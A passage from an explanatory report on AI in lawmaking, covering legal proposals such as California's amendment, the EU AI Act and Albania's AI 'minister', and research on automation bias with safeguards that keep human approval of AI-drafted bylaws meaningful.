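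The Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 guidelines for AI in parliaments recommend human oversight, transparency and accountability, but they are voluntary, and each parliament has to decide which steps to reserve for people. Rey reports that Mauritius set up its governance framework before it deployed any AI. That order seems sensible, because a parliament can more easily reserve a step before its staff depend on software for it.

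### California's proposed amendment

Maggy Krell's proposed amendment to California's constitution would have much stronger legal force, because it would void laws in which AI had replaced human decisions. It would be added to Article IV, which covers the legislature's powers. Krell, who told NPR that "AI is not the 4th branch of government," chose an amendment over an ordinary bill so that voters would have the final say.

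Her aim matches Zamboni's division, and she does not want to ban AI from drafting. But it is hard to specify what may not be used, and by whom, as precisely as Calo demands.

Suppose the invented city had such a rule. These cases get steadily harder:

- A lawyer uses AI to find a parking rule that conflicts with the charge. This is research, which Krell would allow.
- The councillors ask an AI for the best charge, debate its answer for a week and adopt it. People probably made the decision, although every councillor started from the same suggestion.
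- A chatbot changes "provides care for pay" to "is employed to provide care", and nobody notices. The council passes the bylaw, and self-employed carers lose their exemption.

In the last case, no person chose to charge self-employed carers. If a court called that a replaced decision, it might have to void the whole bylaw, including the parts councillors had debated for months. If it didn't, the rule would miss one of the most likely ways for AI to change a law. The words "by whom" matter too, because a lobby group could have used the chatbot and given the councillors a finished draft.

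Voiding laws because AI replaced a lawmaker's decision could also lead opponents of any law to sue for lawmakers' chat records in the hope of finding such a case. Lawmakers might respond by hiding harmless uses of AI. A rule about observable acts would be easier to enforce because a court could tell whether the council had followed it. The rule could require each councillor to vote in person and the negotiators to sign a list of the choices in the bylaw. It couldn't ensure that anyone thought hard about those choices, which is Krell's main concern.

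### What international rules cover

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans some uses and puts strict duties on others that it lists as high-risk. Rangone and Megale found that neither list includes lawmaking. The high-risk category "democratic processes" covers only AI that assists courts or is meant to influence elections and voting. The high-risk duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight therefore do not apply to AI that writes a bylaw or summarises objections.

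Other parts of the Act apply only partly. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test them for serious risks. These duties don't cover how a parliament uses a model, and they might not apply to a model that a parliament builds for its own use.

The Act also covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. If the city were in the EU, it could publish an AI summary of the 4,000 replies under the name of an official who had reviewed it, without mentioning the AI.

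The European Commission can't easily close these gaps. It can add uses to the high-risk list only in areas the list already covers, so adding lawmaking would probably take new legislation. Rangone and Megale prefer voluntary codes of conduct and EU guidelines to separate national rules, which could leave each member state with different safeguards. They also suggest that the Inter-Parliamentary Union could help write a code for parliaments. A voluntary code can explain good practice, but parliaments face no penalty for ignoring it.

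The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It applies to public authorities' use of AI, though not to national defence, and requires countries that join to take measures against AI that undermines democratic institutions. This scope is broad enough to include lawmaking, which the AI Act's high-risk list leaves out. But the convention doesn't name any step that people have to perform, so each country can decide which steps to reserve for them.

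The newest proposal is the Manchester Compact, an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for it on 30 November 2026, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham is mainly worried that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. An agreement on human oversight could also protect lawmaking, but nobody has yet published terms that would tell a council which decisions to reserve for people.

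### How much power residents get

These rules limit what AI may do. The council decides separately how much power to give residents, since a city could use no AI and still ignore what they say.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose six Democracy Levels for measuring how far an authority has handed power to a democratic process. They designed the levels mainly for decisions about AI, such as what rules a company's chatbot should follow, and took inspiration from the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Here is how the levels could apply to a residents' assembly on the congestion charge:

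| Level | What the assembly does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing. The council decides alone. |
| 1 | Gives recommendations, which the council can use as it likes |
| 2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the council changes or vetoes them under a procedure set beforehand |
| 3 | Writes rules that the council has to adopt, unless they are unlawful or unworkable |
| 4 | Meets automatically, with binding power, whenever traffic passes a set level |
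| 5 | Shares control with other democratic bodies over when and how assemblies take place |

Bowling Green's vote on ideas for the county would be at level 1, even though residents cast more than a million votes, because the county can ignore the results. A high level doesn't guarantee a democratic process. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it reviews the company's decisions on individual posts, because it regularly makes binding rulings, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately, including whether participants are representative and well informed and whether the process can withstand manipulation.

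They think the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects other people, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. The congestion charge meets the first two conditions, since a suburban driver without a usable bus can't avoid it. Whether its effects justify an assembly depends partly on the assembly's cost.

The levels affect how carefully the city should check the AI, though they don't measure how much power it has. Suppose an AI mediator drops the carers' exemption from the assembly's final statement. At level 1, the council can put it back, but at level 3 the mistake could become law unless the residents catch it first. A city that promises to follow an assembly's decision should therefore let the assembly members correct and approve the exact text before the promise takes effect.

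### Albania's AI minister

Albania appears to have gone much further by giving an AI a seat in government. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a digital avatar already used on the government's online services platform, as the minister who would oversee public procurement. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reports that he promised decisions on tenders would move from the ministries "into the hands of Diella". He said public tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

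Diella's formal powers are much smaller than its title suggests. The German broadcaster DW reports that the president's list of 16 cabinet members didn't include it. A decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers challenged the arrangement, arguing that it created a ministry with no basis in law. The Constitutional Court rejected their case by a majority on 8 October 2026, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports. It held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. In its full reasons, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as a program for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve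 për ministren virtuale* (2026). Because Diella isn't a minister, the rules on who can be one don't apply to it.

The court left the decrees in place without endorsing an AI minister. It largely found that it had no power to review the decrees, partly because they created no new public office, and that the lawmakers had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of government. Two dissenting judges would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

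It is harder to establish what Diella does in practice. The court describes it as a tool used in tenders, but in MIA's undated announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, spoke of bringing AI into procurement by autumn of "next year". 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* reports that Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message in November 2026. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is due to join Diella soon. There is no documented case of Diella awarding a contract on its own.

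The promise to remove corruption is also in doubt, because the agency that developed Diella is under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The investigation shows why replacing officials with software may only move the opportunity for corruption to the people who build the software and set its criteria, although it doesn't show that Diella favoured any bidder.

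Rama still aims for procurement that runs entirely through AI. Under the five questions, software could compare bids with published criteria, because others can check the result. Officials would still have to choose the criteria, because these trade price against quality and local jobs. They would also have to sign each award, because it binds the government to spend public money. A losing bidder would need a person to challenge, because Diella, as the court described it, can't be held responsible for anything.

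## Keeping human approval from becoming a formality

A city can reserve a decision for its councillors and still leave them no influence over it. Suppose officials in the invented city send out the final bylaw at six in the evening, an hour before the vote. An AI summary describes it clearly, but the councillors have no other version to choose and no time to compare the text with the deal. All 30 vote yes, and the vote is valid.

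### How approval becomes automatic

Lack of time can turn human approval into a formality even without AI. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which a company can win when the person it sues doesn't respond. The court's attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 92 requests. The court had granted all of them, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment.

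Reviewers may also have formal authority that they can't use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff had targets that rewarded them for the number of debt notices they issued, and as a result many of them approved notices without a proper review.

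Approving is the easy choice for a councillor too. Sending the bylaw back delays the buses and annoys her party, but if she lets an error through, she shares the blame with 29 others.

Under European privacy law, a decision about an individual still counts as fully automated if the person approving it routinely applies a machine's results without influencing them, as Spain's data protection agency explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, which Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explicitly mention the risk of over-reliance. But those rules, like the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, don't cover lawmaking.

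### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested for it by asking 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 hard multiple-choice questions about food stamps. Some worked alone, and others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers controlled how often the suggestions were right.

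| Questions | What caseworkers saw | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | No suggestions | 49% |
| All | Suggestions that were right 53 to 73% of the time | 57% |
| All | Suggestions that were right 96 to 100% of the time | 76% |
| 35 questions used to test wrong advice | No suggestion | 38% |
| The same 35 | A correct suggestion | 73% |
| The same 35 | A wrong suggestion | 20% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers could barely tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. The caseworkers also ignored good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65 percent.

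Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

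Other studies found less of this bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, and the effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks close to their real work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less prone to the bias than the general public. Judges often overrule algorithms, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026), and in one trial they followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time.

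Councillors are probably more like the caseworkers than the judges, because they deal with many subjects and can't be experts in all of them. No published experiment appears to have tested elected lawmakers, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists automation bias in policy design as a subject that needs more research.

Higher stakes may not stop people from accepting an AI's mistakes. In a study reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to an AI that was usually wrong cut people's accuracy from 27 to 9 percent. Paying them for correct answers raised it only to 16 percent. Making corrections easier looks more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when doing so took extra effort.

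### Ninety seconds per amendment

Suppose councillors propose 400 amendments to the city's transport plan. An AI system sorts them into groups and recommends which ones to merge, and the committee chair has one ten-hour day to approve its work. Even if she takes no breaks, she has only 90 seconds per amendment.

A 100-word amendment takes about 25 seconds to read. In the remaining minute, the chair could notice that the AI had filed a parking amendment under buses, but she couldn't look up the law it changes or compare the amendment with the other 399. If the AI had merged the two different exemptions for night-shift carers, she would see the mistake only by reading them side by side.

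The chair would also miss some mistakes in the amendments she had time to check. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors, including 55 percent of the largest but only 29 percent of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. If the AI got 20 of the 400 amendments wrong and the chair did as well as those experts, she would catch about 9 mistakes and raise 38 false alarms. She would then have no time left to recheck the 47 amendments she had flagged.

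The chair could instead spend ten minutes on each of 60 amendments. Suppose 40 of the 400 change who pays, who is exempt or where the money goes, and these contain 4 of the AI's 20 mistakes. The table shows how many mistakes she could expect to have in front of her:

| What she reviews | Serious mistakes, out of 4 | Other mistakes, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 amendments chosen at random | 0.6 | 2.4 |
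| The 40 with the highest stakes and 20 others at random | 4 | 0.9 |

The second plan is better for this vote, but the random sample gives a better estimate of how often the AI goes wrong, which would help the council decide whether to use it again. If the AI picks the 40 amendments, one that it has misread may never make the list, so the chair still needs the 20 random ones. The EDPS warns that mistakes can go unnoticed for people whose cases fall outside a sample, and suggests checking more of the cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure.

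The council could also allow more time for review. Spending ten minutes on each of the 400 amendments would take about 67 hours in total, so seven reviewers could finish in a day.

### Safeguards and their cost

The city has several ways to make approval mean more. The costs in this table are invented, but they are plausible for a bylaw as short as the congestion charge:

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Time it takes |
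|---|---|---|
| Disclosing where staff used AI | Councillors mistaking machine text for an official's judgement | One hour |
| Recording the source of each passage | Clauses that nobody asked for | Two days |
| A written human reason for each contested trade-off | Trade-offs that nobody noticed | One day |
| An opposing draft from a separate team | A vote with only one option | Two weeks |
| A right to challenge the draft before the vote | Mistakes that only the people affected would spot | Three weeks |
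| An expiry date on fast-tracked rules | Hasty rules that last for ever | Nothing now, but a review in two years |
| Planted errors | Reviewers who have stopped reading | One day to prepare, half an hour per day of review |

These steps would take almost six weeks if done one after another, or about a quarter of the 5.4 months that AI saved the city. The opposing team could shorten the process by working while the parties negotiate.

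Disclosing AI use takes little effort but is easy to avoid. None of the AI-assisted motions that researchers detected in Sweden's parliament disclosed that AI was used. In AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a ministry answers a freedom of information request by stating that its minister doesn't use chatbots "in his capacity as Digital Minister", which leaves open whether he uses them in any other capacity. The city should therefore ask whether AI was used on the text, no matter who worked on it or in what role.

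A record of sources might even save time, because checking a quotation takes less time than finding it. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that makes a recommendation on each legal requirement and highlights the exact passage in the case file that it is based on. In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than those without it, and they caught most of its mistakes. But the students had training and up to ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as the court's staff get.

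The record should contain original words, because an AI's explanation of its advice can mislead people. The EDPS describes a study of 220 clinicians, who chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

Councillors should write down their reasons, as well as their aims, before they see what the AI recommends. They might have to explain, for example, why carers on night shifts pay nothing when cleaners on night shifts pay £5. A chatbot can write a good answer in seconds, so councillors should also have to defend their answers at a public meeting.

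A second AI system, from a different developer, could help the opposing team. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If the first draft of the bylaw omits self-employed carers, a second AI may well miss them too. The opposing team should therefore include people who would lose under the first draft, and write its own version before reading that draft.

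A right to challenge protects only those who use it, and in the Los Angeles debt cases, just 6 percent of the people companies sued responded. Verfassungsblog (2025) discusses online platforms that must involve a person only after someone complains about an automated decision, and questions whether such a late review is enough to correct errors. The city should take challenges before the vote, phone some of the people most affected, and have someone who can change the text reply to each objection.

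Expiry dates postpone the work of reviewing rules. If the city fast-tracks 20 rules a year and each lasts two years, the council will soon have 20 renewals a year on top of its new business. It may then renew them all in one vote, making renewal a formality too. Each renewal should depend on new evidence, such as traffic counts. Expiry dates are also less suitable for rules that long-term investments depend on. A bus company may not buy buses if the charge that pays for them could lapse in two years.

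Airport security already uses planted errors. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage, then tells screeners whether they caught them. People are bad at spotting rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Better AI could therefore make its reviewers less alert, because they would seldom see a mistake.

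Planted errors are less certain to keep people alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted errors worked no better than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also caused more false alarms.

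Planted errors are more useful for measuring how well a review works. Suppose a clerk plants 20 errors in the amendments, and the chair finds 10 of them along with 6 of the AI's mistakes. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, the AI made about 12 mistakes and the chair missed about 6. The clerk has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the vote, or the council might pass one.

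### Interruptions on purpose

The Digital Democracy Lab, part of an EU-funded project, deliberately slowed users down in four workshops in October and November 2024, something software designers usually try to avoid. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshops, which all discussed how the EU could make the labour market's transition to AI fair. About 30 people took part in Brussels, half of them from policymaking bodies. The other workshops had 16 economics students in Kraków, 12 adults in Madrid, and 12 people from technology and design in Dublin.

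Each group had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could ask it only questions that everyone in the group had agreed on. A facilitator typed them in, and the answers appeared on a shared screen. Participants could see the chatbot's 30 sources and choose among them. A quiz sorted each person into one of eight types, such as "technology skeptic", and these types affected how the chatbot framed its answers. Online services usually hide this kind of profiling, but the lab showed it to participants so that they could object.

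Many people complained that the types were polarising and too simple. They also criticised what the AI's policy summaries left out. The students in Kraków dismissed government sources, while people in Madrid were wary of news media. Having to agree on a question led groups to discuss what they wanted to know before they turned to solutions.

These findings come from field notes and hour-long debriefs with the facilitators. The workshops had no comparison group without interruptions, and nobody counted how many AI mistakes the participants caught, so the findings can't show that interruptions improve decisions. The interruptions slowed the discussions and needed skilled facilitators, and some caused by software faults only annoyed people. Ohren and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the interruptions has power over the discussion.

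The shared question is still worth copying because it takes little effort. If the Civic Party and the Suburban Alliance had to agree on what to ask the AI about carers, they might discover before drafting starts that they mean different things by "carers".

### Skills, suppliers and settings

A lawyer who has never drafted a bylaw will find it hard to judge a machine's draft. Medaglia lists loss of skill among public servants as a risk at every stage of policymaking. Coglianese told NPR that legislators who rely on AI too much might "start to abdicate" to it without thinking problems through. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automation leaves people to monitor a system that does the job better than they can. No one seems to have measured yet how AI affects drafting skills.

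The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises organisations to test staff regularly without the system. The city could also have its lawyers draft one bylaw in ten without AI. If each of those takes 3 months instead of 0.3, the average drafting time rises to 0.57 months (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 3), which is almost double but still less than a fifth of the time drafting took before AI.

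Medaglia also warns about depending on a few dominant suppliers. Even the assistant that researchers built for the Los Angeles court runs on OpenAI's models and uses Microsoft software to read scanned pages. If a supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model, the city may have no quick replacement. The city should keep its instructions, source records and planted errors in its own files, and test a second supplier's model on them every year. It could also use these files to check whether an update had changed the results.

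Whoever configures the system can have more influence than the people who review its output. EU Policy Lab (2025) had hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with advice from an AI. They were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not developers had programmed the AI to be fair. The fair version reduced gender bias, so the outcome depended on a setting that the professionals did not correct for.

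A small software setting can also make approval a formality. In the law students' experiment, the website marked as satisfied every requirement that a student hadn't reached within ten minutes. If the council's software did the same, it would approve every amendment that the chair ran out of time to read. The council should set the software to count unread items as unapproved, publish the system's instructions, and record who changes them.

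### Signs that approval has become nominal

A rejection rate near zero is the best-known sign that approval has become a formality. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95 percent of cases, according to the EDPS. That figure alone can't show whether officers deferred to the system or agreed with it because it was usually right. The council therefore needs a separate estimate of the AI's error rate. If careful checks of a random sample show that the AI gets 5 percent of amendments wrong, but reviewers reject only 0.5 percent, the reviewers are missing at least nine in ten mistakes.

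A higher rejection rate isn't proof of careful review either. The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment said they followed the chatbot about 70 percent of the time, and this rate hardly changed with the chatbot's quality. A manager who saw them reject about three suggestions in ten might have thought they were checking carefully.

Other signs also need a second look, because each can have a harmless cause:

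| Sign | Harmless explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers spend as long on easy items as on hard ones | The items are similar | Compare the time spent with the time needed to read the text |
| Approvals speed up before a deadline | Reviewers left the easy items until last | Recheck a sample from the final hour |
| Two reviewers never disagree | The cases are clear | Have each decide without seeing the other's answer |
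| Written reasons repeat the AI's wording | The wording was good | Ask the councillor to explain the choice aloud |
| Only one version ever reaches a vote | Everybody prefers it | Ask who dropped the others, and why |
| Planted errors get through | They were unusually hard | Give them to a fresh reviewer with more time |

When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it made the decisions alone. If the council followed this advice, it would stop counting the chair's 90-second approvals as human decisions. It would then have to give her more time or send fewer amendments through the AI.
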